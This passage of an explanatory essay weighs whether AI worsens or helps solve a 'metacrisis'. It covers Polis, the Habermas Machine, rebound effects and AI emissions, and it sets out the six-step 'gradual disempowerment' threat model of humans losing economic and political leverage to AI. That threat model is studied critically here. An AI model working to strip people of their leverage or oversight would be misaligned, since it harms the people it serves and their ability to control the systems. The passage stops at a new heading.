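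Harris replied that rivals have often cooperated when their survival was at stake. One of his examples is the treaty that divided the Indus rivers between India and Pakistan. He wrongly says they signed it during a war, but the example still supports his point. The two countries signed it in 1960 and kept to it through three wars, until India suspended it in April 2025. The treaty gave each country the use of three rivers, so they had relatively little to decide together. Harris accepts that an agreement about AI would be harder to design.

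Harris also thinks AI has made it cheaper to compete with companies that do harm. Challenging Facebook once required investors, who then demanded endless growth. Now that AI can write the code, he said, a social network might cost each user less than a dollar a year. But most people stay on a network because their friends are there, so Harris wants people to move in large groups. That is another coordination problem, though a much smaller one than disarmament.

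### Can AI supply wisdom?

Even builders with plenty of time would have to decide how much of the wisdom Schmachtenberger asks for could come from a machine. His own sources suggest that little could. He draws on the British psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, whose *The Master and His Emissary* (2009) contrasts two ways of attending to the world. In Schmachtenberger's summary, the master perceives the whole directly, without words or symbols, while the emissary picks out whatever is useful for a goal and works on that. The emissary should serve the master but has taken over, and AI multiplies the emissary's powers.

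McGilchrist links pursuing a goal with the left half of the brain and asking whether the goal is worth pursuing with the right, and some neuroscientists think he stretches the evidence. But one can distinguish the two activities without knowing where in the brain either happens.

John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, studies "relevance realisation", the ability to pick out what matters in a situation from countless facts. In 2024 he, Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argued that living things can do this because they have to keep themselves alive, and that no algorithm can do it in the same way. If so, AI could pursue goals very well and still depend on people to notice when the goals were wrong. This is a bold claim, and earlier predictions of what computers would never do have often been wrong. According to *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, Vervaeke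 and McGilchrist also want cultural change for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as a "meaning crisis", so a safer world might not satisfy them.

In the interview on The Singju Post, Williamson asked why wisdom couldn't be programmed too. Harris said that in some ways it could, and then talked mostly about people. He said wisdom comes from asking how to design a technology. A wise designer of social media, for example, would not make videos play automatically. But a company that gave up autoplay alone would lose users to its competitors, so a rule would have to apply to all of them. On this view, an AI doesn't need to be wise. People supply the judgement, and the tools help them hear one another and keep their agreements. This is much easier to defend than a hope for wise machines, but it gives AI a smaller part in the remedy.

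### Who would carry out the reform?

Governments would still have to adopt the tools and make the rules. If Schmachtenberger is right, lobbying and rivalry have already disabled those governments, so the plan depends on the kind of working institutions it is meant to create.

But bad institutions have sometimes repaired themselves. In 1831 Old Sarum, a hill with almost no residents, sent two members to the British Parliament, while Manchester sent none. The next year Parliament abolished dozens of such seats, although many of its members owed their places to the old system. It did so partly because crowds had rioted in several cities, reformers were organising across the country, and many of the rich feared a revolution. Reformers can also begin where government still works fairly well, as Tang did in Taiwan, and hope that others copy what succeeds.

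The pressure in 1832 came from people whom the powerful could not do without. Landowners and manufacturers needed workers, and the government needed soldiers who would obey. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how AI could weaken this kind of pressure even if no machine ever tried to seize power. They also presented the argument as a position paper, *Position* (2025), at a leading machine-learning conference. It has six steps:

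1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
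5. Trouble spreads from one system to another, for example when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

People have more power over a government that depends on them for taxes. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion from ordinary people's wages and spending and $20 billion from companies that run on AI. A general strike that halves the $80 billion costs the government $40 billion, so it has to listen. If the AI companies later provide $80 billion and ordinary people $20 billion, the same strike costs it $10 billion. People can still vote, but they have lost much of their power to make the government respect the result.

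Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to depend less on soldiers too, which Forethought's study warned could make coups easier. Law could also become so complicated that people would need an AI to tell them their rights.

The nearest existing comparison is with states that depend on oil revenue. A government that can sell oil has less need to tax its citizens, and so less reason to consult them. On The Great Simplification, Harris called the AI version the "intelligence curse". He argued that a country that gets its income from data centres has a reason to invest in them and neglect its people.

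Political scientists disagree about how strongly oil affects democracy. Michael Ross finds that it has helped dictators stay in power since about 1980. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered a large oilfield in 1969. It remains one, and has saved much of its oil money in a public fund now worth about $2 trillion. Institutions may therefore survive such wealth if they are strong before it arrives. But Norway still needed its workers and soldiers, so its example is only partly reassuring about AI.

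Petr Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like this leave out the public. He says they include only feedback that makes matters worse, and imagine a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. This could begin well before the technology is ready, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people start because they expect advanced AI.

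Jedlička's objection has plenty of historical support, since workers and voters have often changed how a technology spread. But people need leverage to resist, and the third step of the argument describes them losing it. The objection is therefore strongest while employers and governments still need people. He also does not claim that the opposition would win, or that the conflict would do less damage than the AI.

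Kulveit and colleagues suggest several remedies, including faster democratic processes and AI delegates that represent individual people. Schmachtenberger and Harris want much the same. But a delegate that does all of a citizen's political thinking would itself replace human thought with AI. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that protecting people in one system can shift the burden to another. For example, if government protects people from an economy that no longer needs them, their protection depends on whether they still control the government.

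*Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent humans from gradually losing power to AI. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the paper but knows of no good solution either, and every option he has seen seems horrible to him.

### What would have to come first

Schmachtenberger can consistently believe that AI accelerates the crisis and could also help end it, because the same software can do harm when competitors use it against one another and good when people use it within agreed limits. But if AI is as "omni use" as he says, software that finds what divided voters agree on will also help a propagandist find what divides them further. He needs a reason to expect such tools to help cooperation more than manipulation. Rules about who may run and inspect them might provide one, but that would again mean the institutions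 have to come before the AI.

His reply to Hagens puts restraint before both. But an agreement among rivals to slow down would require the global coordination that the new system was supposed to make possible. The plan can still work if the first agreement is small. The first nuclear test ban treaty, in 1963, stopped American, Soviet and British tests in the air but let them continue underground. Governments could similarly agree to check AI for one danger, long before anyone settles how 8 billion people should make decisions together.

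Gradual disempowerment would limit the time people have to make reforms. Suppose their bargaining power falls by 20% a year as AI takes over their work, and they can force through a reform only while they have at least half their original power. They have three years, because they keep 51% after the third year and 41% after the fourth. If they slow the loss to 10% a year, they have six. Nobody knows the real numbers, and power might disappear suddenly or hardly at all. But the example shows why a slowdown helps only people who are already working on the reforms, and why they should not wait for a complete slowdown before they start.

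Harris told Williamson that this is "literally the last time that our political voice will matter". He is more certain than the evidence justifies, but if he is even partly right, people should secure their rights and a share of the income from AI while employers and governments still need them.

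## 2023 to 2026: Solving the problems one by one with AI

Harris and Schmachtenberger want people to reform their institutions before AI becomes too powerful to control. Many people who build and fund AI see no need to wait for those reforms. They treat disease, hunger and climate change as separate problems with technical solutions, and expect AI to find those solutions under existing governments and markets.

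Three writers have made well-known versions of this case. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, makes it almost without conditions. Amodei expects AI to transform medicine but is much less sure about politics. Buterin thinks the outcome depends heavily on which technologies people build first.

### More technology, with few conditions

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen writes that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology", including the problems that technology caused. As evidence, he lists past successes, such as the high-yield crops of the Green Revolution, which were invented to relieve starvation, and electric light, which was invented to relieve darkness. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says that slowing it down will lead to deaths it could have prevented, including those from car crashes,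 pandemics and friendly fire.

Like Schmachtenberger, Andreessen thinks of the market as a form of intelligence, but he trusts it. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value of their inventions and the rest goes to everyone else. The estimate leaves out harm to people who neither make nor buy the product, so it would have counted the benefits of leaded petrol to motorists but not the harm to other people. Nordhaus was well aware of such harms, and later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on the economic cost of carbon emissions.

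Andreessen admits that natural resources have sharp limits, and he denies being a utopian. Most of the obstacles he names are other people's ideas, among them "sustainability", "existential risk" and "the limits of growth". He especially blames the precautionary principle for the shortage of nuclear power. Under this principle, people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. He has a good point, since coal has killed hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution. However, high building costs also stopped many reactors.

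But even clean energy would heat the planet if people used enough of it. Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy use to that of rich countries, then multiply it by a thousand. At the American rate of roughly 9 kilowatts per person, 8 billion people would use 72 terawatts, and a thousand times that is 72,000 terawatts. Nearly all of it would end up as heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so the planet would have to shed 60% more heat than it does now, and would warm by tens of degrees even without carbon dioxide emissions. He may mean the number rhetorically, or expect people to use much of the energy on other planets.

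### How much does being smarter help?

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is far more careful. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. But he argues that extra intelligence helps only where intelligence is scarce, just as extra pilots do little for an air force that is short of planes. The pace of cell growth, missing data, and slow-changing laws and habits would still limit this AI.

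He thinks a lack of intelligence often holds biology back. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, people could get the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

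Experiments are the obvious limit on how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a new treatment takes ten years to develop, with four spent on thinking and planning and six on experiments and trials. An AI that does the thinking and planning ten times faster would cut the total to 6.4 years, but speeding up this work alone could never bring it below six.

Amodei answers that AI can shorten the six years too. Labs can run many projects at once, and trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so if a weak drug needs 2,000 patients, one with five times the effect needs about 80. This argument is persuasive for drugs that act quickly, but less so for ageing or Alzheimer's disease, where researchers may have to wait years to see whether anything has changed.

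He is less confident about everything outside the laboratory. He expects AI to make it much cheaper to limit climate change, but says that politics and habits will still matter. He sees no strong reason to think AI favours peace over war or democracy over dictatorship. He proposes that democracies work together to get ahead, partly by keeping advanced chips from their adversaries, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that join them. His hopeful future therefore depends on democracies winning an arms race, the kind of contest that Schmachtenberger wants to end.

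Amodei worries more about institutions in his later writing. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that it is "deeply unclear" whether social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. In a separate policy essay, he accepts that regulation has made products safer, but warns that it can reduce their benefits and discourage invention.

Amodei's forecast about disease has become bolder. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) covers a video that Anthropic made in November for people who might buy its shares. Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, quotes Amodei as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". In his 2024 essay, he expected some rare cancers to persist and warned that doctors might be unable to reverse existing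 damage from Alzheimer's. He may have since learned something that justifies dropping these qualifications, but a company selling shares also has a reason to leave them out.

### Building the defences first

Buterin answered Andreessen within weeks. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he agrees that delaying technology does enormous harm, and notes that even the world wars caused only small dips in the long rise of life expectancy. He disagrees that the profit motive will lead to the right inventions. He writes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, but only because people set out to fix it. Solar panels, for example, became cheap after concern about the climate led governments and companies to fund decades of research.

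He wants people to favour technologies that protect over those that help attackers, without putting a central authority in charge. He calls this "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His examples include air filters, fast vaccines, secure phones and software that helps people check claims online. He uses Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade, as a model of how good defences allow a country to manage with a weak central government.

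Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) describes a pandemic in 2042 that fizzles out because buildings have clean air and most people stay at home when they test positive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Clean air alone would halve that to 1.5. If instead 60% of infected people stayed at home and infected nobody, the average would be 1.2. In either case the outbreak would still grow, but more slowly. With both measures the average would be 0.6, and the outbreak would die away.

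Defences like these can work while rivalry continues, which seriously challenges the idea that the underlying causes must be removed first. An office that installs filters will have healthier staff whatever the office next door does. But the filters also protect visitors and everyone the visitors meet later, and nobody pays the office for that, so it will probably install too few. Buterin recognises this problem and has spent years designing ways to fund projects that benefit everyone.

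The objection he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon to build all these defences. He responded by supporting legal liability and a way to pause the largest computers in an emergency. He also expects governments to exempt their militaries from safety rules, although he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe. Another obstacle he sees is that powerful people are becoming less willing to cooperate.

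Defensive technology also works poorly against harms that have no attacker. Nobody can shield the climate from everyone's exhaust pipes the way a filter keeps a virus out of a room. Buterin met a small version of this problem at Gitcoin Grants, a fund for public projects that gives more to those with many donors. He suggested letting people pay $1 to reduce the money a project received, so that they could register harm as well as benefit. In his words, "lots of people hated it". He concluded that decentralised groups find it very hard to deal with negative externalities, which is much of what Schmachtenberger says about the world.

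### A theorem and a protein

AI's scientific results in 2026 went well beyond what most people expected when Andreessen and Buterin wrote. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

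Mathematics has hardly any of the bottlenecks on Amodei's list. Nobody has to grow cells or recruit patients, and a computer can check the answer. The proof is excellent evidence that AI can solve problems the best human minds could not solve for more than 160 years, but weaker evidence that it can solve malaria or soil erosion, where having the right idea is only part of the work.

Four days later OpenAI published a result closer to medicine, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. It showed that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins, which had usually required specialised biology software. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, the designed proteins showed signs of attaching to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to the news site UA.News, summarising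 a report in Nature. That rate is useful because a lab that tested 40 designs would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that attached, if each had an independent 11% chance.

A protein that attaches to its target may still do nothing for a patient. To be a useful drug, it must also reach the right part of the body, change the course of the disease, avoid provoking the immune system, and be possible to manufacture. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. Even approved remedies don't reach everyone who needs them. A measles vaccine has existed since 1963, yet measles still kills roughly 100,000 people a year, most of them young children. Amodei also distinguishes curing a disease from eradicating it, and guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

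AI could help with some of these later steps, for instance by planning vaccine deliveries. But a clinic without a nurse or a refrigerator needs money, and someone has to decide to spend it there.

### When a fix moves the harm

Schmachtenberger's main reply to the optimists is that even after a remedy succeeds, he expects the harm to turn up somewhere else if incentives stay the same.

The Green Revolution, which heads Andreessen's list, supports this up to a point. New varieties of wheat and rice fed hundreds of millions of people and helped end the threat of famine in India from the 1960s, but they needed a lot of water. In the state of Punjab, farmers pump it from underground with electricity that the government has given them free for most of the time since 1997. Because pumping costs them almost nothing, the water table has fallen across much of the state. A change in incentives could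 remedy this without a new civilisation, and Punjab has experimented with paying farmers for electricity they do not use.

Smallpox is a counterexample. Vaccination had wiped it out by 1980, and the harm did not reappear in another form. Nobody had been making money from smallpox, so nobody had a reason to replace it. The two cases suggest a narrower rule than Schmachtenberger's. A fix is likely to move the harm elsewhere when it makes a profitable activity cheaper and some of the harm from that activity falls on other people. By that rule, the optimists have a strong case for most diseases, and energy should be among their hardest cases.

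### Why a saving can disappear

The rebound effect is extra use caused by greater efficiency, which cancels part or all of the saving. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when he argued that better steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours a day to answer questions, and new chips cut the energy per question by 20%. If people ask the same number of questions, daily use falls to 80 megawatt-hours. But cheaper answers may lead people to ask more questions.

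| Extra questions | Energy used per day | Saving | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 MWh | 20 MWh | 0% |
| 10% | 88 MWh | 12 MWh | 40% |
| 25% | 100 MWh | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 120 MWh | −20 MWh | 200% |

If new chips cut the energy per question by 20%, the data centre's total energy use rises once demand grows by more than 25%, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If the chips halved the energy per question, demand would have to more than double before total use rose. Only questions that people ask because of the new chips count as rebound. If the company would have gained the extra customers anyway, serving them with the old chips would have used even more energy.

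Andreessen welcomes this mechanism, since falling prices and growing demand are what he means by abundance. Electric light is another of his examples. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson calculated in 2006 that light in Britain cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, and that each person used 6,500 times as much of it. Incomes had also grown fifteenfold, so cheaper light was not the only cause of the increase. Few people would want to go back to candles, but better lamps did not reduce spending on light.

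Rebound is usually smaller than this. Studies of heating and driving in rich countries often find that it cancels 10% to 30% of the expected saving. In 2021, Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed estimates for whole economies and concluded that rebound might cancel more than half. In 2020, Eric Masanet and colleagues found that the world's data centres did 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 while using only about 6% more electricity. Growing demand therefore does not always cancel efficiency gains, even in a competitive industry.

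### What AI emits and what it might save

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, estimated in *Energy and AI* in April 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. Its main forecast for 2030 was about 945 terawatt-hours, which assumed that chips would keep becoming more efficient and that shortages of equipment and grid connections would slow some construction. The agency made this forecast before the rapid advances of 2026, so demand may well be higher.

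The same report estimated how much using AI to run factories, buildings, vehicles and power grids more efficiently could cut carbon dioxide emissions. In *Green and intelligent*, also from 2025, Nicholas Stern and colleagues made a larger estimate for electricity, meat and dairy, and cars, assuming that AI would help cleaner products improve and spread faster. The table shows both sets of estimates for 2035.

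| Estimate for 2035 | Million tonnes a year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre emissions, IEA main forecast | 300 | Power grids become cleaner and growth is moderate |
| Data-centre emissions, IEA fast growth | 500 | Companies build data centres with fewer delays |
| Data-centre emissions, Stern and colleagues | 400 to 1,600 | A wide range of growth in AI's use of power |
| Emissions avoided, IEA | 1,400 | Existing AI tools spread widely, with no new breakthroughs |
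| Emissions avoided, Stern and colleagues | 3,200 to 5,400 | AI speeds up the switch to cleaner products in three sectors |

On these figures, AI could prevent several times the emissions it causes, but the savings are less certain than the emissions. Companies are already building the data centres and will use the electricity because they profit from it. The savings depend on millions of other firms and households changing what they do. The IEA says there is currently no momentum that would ensure these changes, and that rebound effects could reduce the savings. Stern and colleagues think governments would have to steer AI towards these uses. The older, widely repeated estimate that AI could cut world emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030 comes from the Boston Consulting Group, which extrapolated from its experience with its own clients.

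If data centres emit 300 million tonnes and full adoption of AI saves 1,400 million, the world needs to get about 21% of the way to full adoption for the savings to offset the emissions. With emissions of 500 million tonnes, it needs to get 36% of the way. If rebound cancels half the savings, those figures rise to 43% and 71%. All these figures slightly overstate the adoption needed to offset AI's own emissions, because data centres also handle email and video.

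It is also too favourable to AI, because neither estimate of savings subtracts the emissions from the extra fossil fuels that AI helps companies produce. In 2019 ExxonMobil said that Microsoft's cloud and data tools could help it produce up to 50,000 more barrels a day in Texas and New Mexico. If that were all oil, burning it would release nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, though some of it would replace oil from elsewhere. Engineers could also use much the same software to choose a site for a wind farm.

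The metacrisis reply is fairly convincing on energy. As long as emitting carbon costs little or nothing, AI will help anyone who can profit from using it, including some people who will increase emissions. Andreessen points out that the average American emits less carbon than a century ago, but the US population has tripled since then, and warming depends on total emissions.

The reply is weaker as an argument for changing everything first. Under an enforced limit on total emissions, like the American one on sulphur dioxide, rebound cannot push emissions above the limit, however much people use the cheaper service. Extending such limits to carbon dioxide worldwide is harder, but better batteries and solar panels help by making the limits cheaper to meet. Technology and incentives can each help to change the other, so people can work on both at once.

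### The outages of November 2026

Computer security seemed a good example of solving problems one by one, because AI had become very good at finding flaws in software. Then, between 11 and 17 November 2026, a string of failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

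The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The exception was the National Security Agency, whose outage the US director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

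Alf Rehn, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, goes further in *AI and the Polycrisis* (2026), a post for ADD, a Danish research project on algorithms and democracy. Drawing on a Washington Post report, he blames hurried patching for a series of network outages. Officials have confirmed that cause for only one of them, though he may be right about others.

The mechanism is plausible. If each patch has a one in a thousand chance of breaking something important, an organisation that installs 50 patches in a month has about a 5% chance of an outage, and one that installs 1,000 has a 63% chance. This can happen even if every patch fixes a real flaw, and it can happen without AI. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

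Hurried engineers have too little time to test every patch, so Bales's account of overstretched capacity fits this case better than a shared root cause, which adds little to the explanation. Ordinary remedies include hiring more testers or installing each update on a few machines before the rest. However, waiting to install an update everywhere also gives attackers more time.

Rehn also thinks that optimists and pessimists both picture AI as one powerful mind, when people have actually released a huge number of forgetful agents, each fixing problems in its own area. He compares them to the Minions, the cheerful and destructive helpers in the animated films. He offers no figures on how often one agent's repair breaks another's, and AI agents have also found and fixed many flaws without causing any outage. But if he is right, making each agent cleverer will not be enough to prevent this, because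 an agent can do its own task perfectly and still break something another system relies on if it has no information about that dependency.

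## 2024 to 2026: Experiments with AI that helps people agree

Like Rehn's agents, people who share a problem often work on separate parts of it without knowing what the others need. Schmachtenberger hopes AI can help large numbers of people find things out and make decisions together. According to *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance*, one of his examples is Taiwan, where citizens have used software called Polis since 2015 to look for common ground on new laws. In more recent experiments, AI itself has written statements of common ground.

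### How Polis finds common ground

In 2014, protesters led by students occupied government buildings in Taiwan for more than three weeks over a trade agreement with China. The government then invited some of the activists to build a platform for discussing new laws. They called it vTaiwan and built it around Polis, a tool that Colin Megill and some friends had developed in Seattle.

A Polis user sees one short statement at a time and votes to agree, disagree or pass. Users can add statements but cannot reply to anyone else's. Tang said in MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) that the lack of replies gives trolls much less reason to troll.

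*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains the calculation. The software records an agreement as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone has not voted on a statement, it fills in the average vote. It then turns the table of votes into a flat map, on which people who voted alike appear close together, and divides them into two to five groups. It scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it.

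Suppose 200 opponents of Uber, the ride-hailing company, and 100 supporters vote on two statements. "Ban Uber" gets votes from 95% of the opponents and 10% of the supporters, or 200 votes in all. "Drivers must carry insurance" gets votes from 65% of each group, or 195 in all. An ordinary count puts the ban first. Polis multiplies the two groups' approval rates, which gives the ban a score of about 0.1 (0.95 × 0.10) and insurance about 0.42 (0.65 × 0.65), so insurance comes first. A large group cannot push a statement to the top of this ranking without support from the small one.

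None of this needs a chatbot. The method that draws the map dates from 1901.

### What it changed in Taiwan

vTaiwan took up the real Uber dispute in 2015. Within days the voters had split into two groups, with Uber's opponents about twice as numerous as its supporters. Members of both groups then started writing statements that might win votes from the other side, many of them about safety and insurance. Seven statements ended up with almost universal approval, including that private passenger vehicles should be registered and that drivers should be free to join several fleets.

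In May 2016 the government agreed to ratify these points. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports that taxis would no longer have to be yellow, and that high-end services using apps could operate if they did not undercut existing services on price. But many Uber drivers still had no licence. Fortune's *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016) reports that in December the legislature raised the maximum fine from T$150,000 to T$25 million, or about $780,000, the highest in the world for such services. Uber complained that the legislators had acted "without consultation".

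Uber then worked through car-rental firms, until the transport ministry banned that too in 2019. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that by December of that year, 7,000 to 8,000 of Uber's roughly 12,000 drivers had obtained taxi permits, and the company had promised to operate within a government taxi scheme that allowed metering by app. This was fairly close to what the voters had asked for in 2015, but it took four years, heavy fines and a ban.

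A proposal on selling alcohol online was less successful and never became law. After years of deadlock, about 450 citizens agreed within weeks on rules such as having buyers collect their orders from convenience stores, where staff could check their age. The government put the rules into a draft bill in April 2016, but a new president then took office and withdrew all pending bills.

vTaiwan's website said that 80% of its 26 cases up to August 2018 had led to "decisive government action", but no government ever had to act on the results. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create the platform, called it "a tiger without teeth". In a later remark quoted by Noveck, in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, he said that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018.

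Join, a similar platform inside the government, had reached far more people by 2018, nearly 5 million of Taiwan's 23 million. An agency that agrees to take part must answer any petition with more than 5,000 signatures point by point, though it can still refuse what the petition asks for. One petition called for caning drunk drivers and child abusers, but the statements that won broad support were about prevention, such as fitting cars with alcohol locks.

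Taiwan's experience is good evidence that people who seem deeply divided can share practical aims, at least on new questions where few have settled views. It is much weaker evidence about old disputes over money, because the government chose not to use vTaiwan for pension reform or labour law.

### How far to trust the map

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that vaguer statements did no better than clear ones in four Polis conversations, judging each statement by its support in whichever of two groups liked it less. Vagueness might be expected to help, since hardly anybody opposes "a fair regulatory regime", one of the phrases in the Uber consensus. The paper suggests that a vague proposal may fail to reassure either side about what would happen.

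The groups Polis produces are less reliable than they look. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 conversations with at least 100 participants each and found that the results depended a good deal on choices by the software's developers and the organisers. Organisers write the opening statements and decide which new ones to admit, and participants had access to less than half of the statements. Each time Polis redraws the map, it starts from the previous version, so an outsider cannot reproduce the final groups even with all the votes. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that some people may be placed in a group whose typical member holds a position far from their own.

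These flaws matter most when someone claims that the public is divided into a certain number of camps. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a vTaiwan consultation on regulating AI in which Polis found five opinion groups. Polis can report at most five, so there may have been more. It is safer to rely on a finding that nearly everyone supports a statement, because such a statement will score well however the software draws the groups.

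Governments have kept using the software anyway. Gelauff lists projects in Finland, the Netherlands and Hawaii, and a version for Britain's Department for Education. The largest conversation in the data, run by a German political movement in 2018, had 33,547 participants. But participants could only vote on short statements or add new ones. They could not explain their reasons to one another, a gap that language models might fill.

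### Inside the Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. It works in five steps:

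1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winner, or the top few to rank for themselves.
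5. Each person privately criticises the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with the criticisms included.

The count in step 4 favours compromise. Suppose two people want the voting age lowered for all elections, two want it left at 18, and one wants it lowered for local elections only. The first four people's second choice is the local option, and the fifth person's is lowering it for all elections. The local option has the fewest first choices, but it wins because it beats each of the others by three votes to two in a head-to-head contest. The team found that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements people liked.

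To compare the machine with people, the team recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The team trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the team accounted for length. The machine's advantage over these amateur mediators was clear but modest, and a professional might have done better.

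Groups also became less divided after using the machine. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. In an exploratory analysis, however, groups converged about as much when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the convergence may be an effect of mediation in general. The machine's advantages are that it takes seconds and might eventually handle far larger groups. A human mediator would need more than four hours just to read the opinions of a thousand people who each wrote 65 words, the average in the study.

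Minority views were fairly well represented. People who held them made up 29% of the average divided group, and the first statements gave their views a weight of 29%, which rose to 36% after the criticisms.

In 2023 the team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The team found no evidence that bias in the machine's statements had caused these shifts. But the same researchers ran both studies in the same country, so a test by another team, on people with more at stake, would add a lot to the evidence.

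### Objections, and a harder case

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections. Volpe argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what the system maximises is already a political choice. For example, if tenants and landlords both endorse a statement about better communication, that is a success by the system's measure, even though the rent has not changed. The objection is strongest when such a statement replaces a vote, and much weaker when it is a draft that people can reject.

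Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people who only write to a machine miss the chance to get to know one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, also calls for AI to support relationships between the people in a discussion. These relationships may matter because people who have met may be more willing to keep an agreement.

A project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders tried similar methods during a war. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes how the organisers looked for statements that had high support even in the demographic group that favoured them least. About 138 people took part in 2024, and the final statements, including demands to world leaders, won at least 84% support on each side. That much agreement is impressive during a war, but the peacebuilders already wanted to find common ground, and none of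 them had military authority.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain why larger discussions are difficult using a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin: it is hard to include everybody, count them equally and have them think carefully, all at once. AI can do the mediator's reading, but citizens still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to remove this limit by giving each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf. This saves people time because they do less of the thinking that deliberation was meant to encourage.

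The machine also does not check facts. If all five members of a group believe that a vaccine contains microchips, it may write a clear and balanced statement of that belief. Correcting false beliefs is a different skill, which researchers have also measured.

### Talking people out of beliefs, and into them

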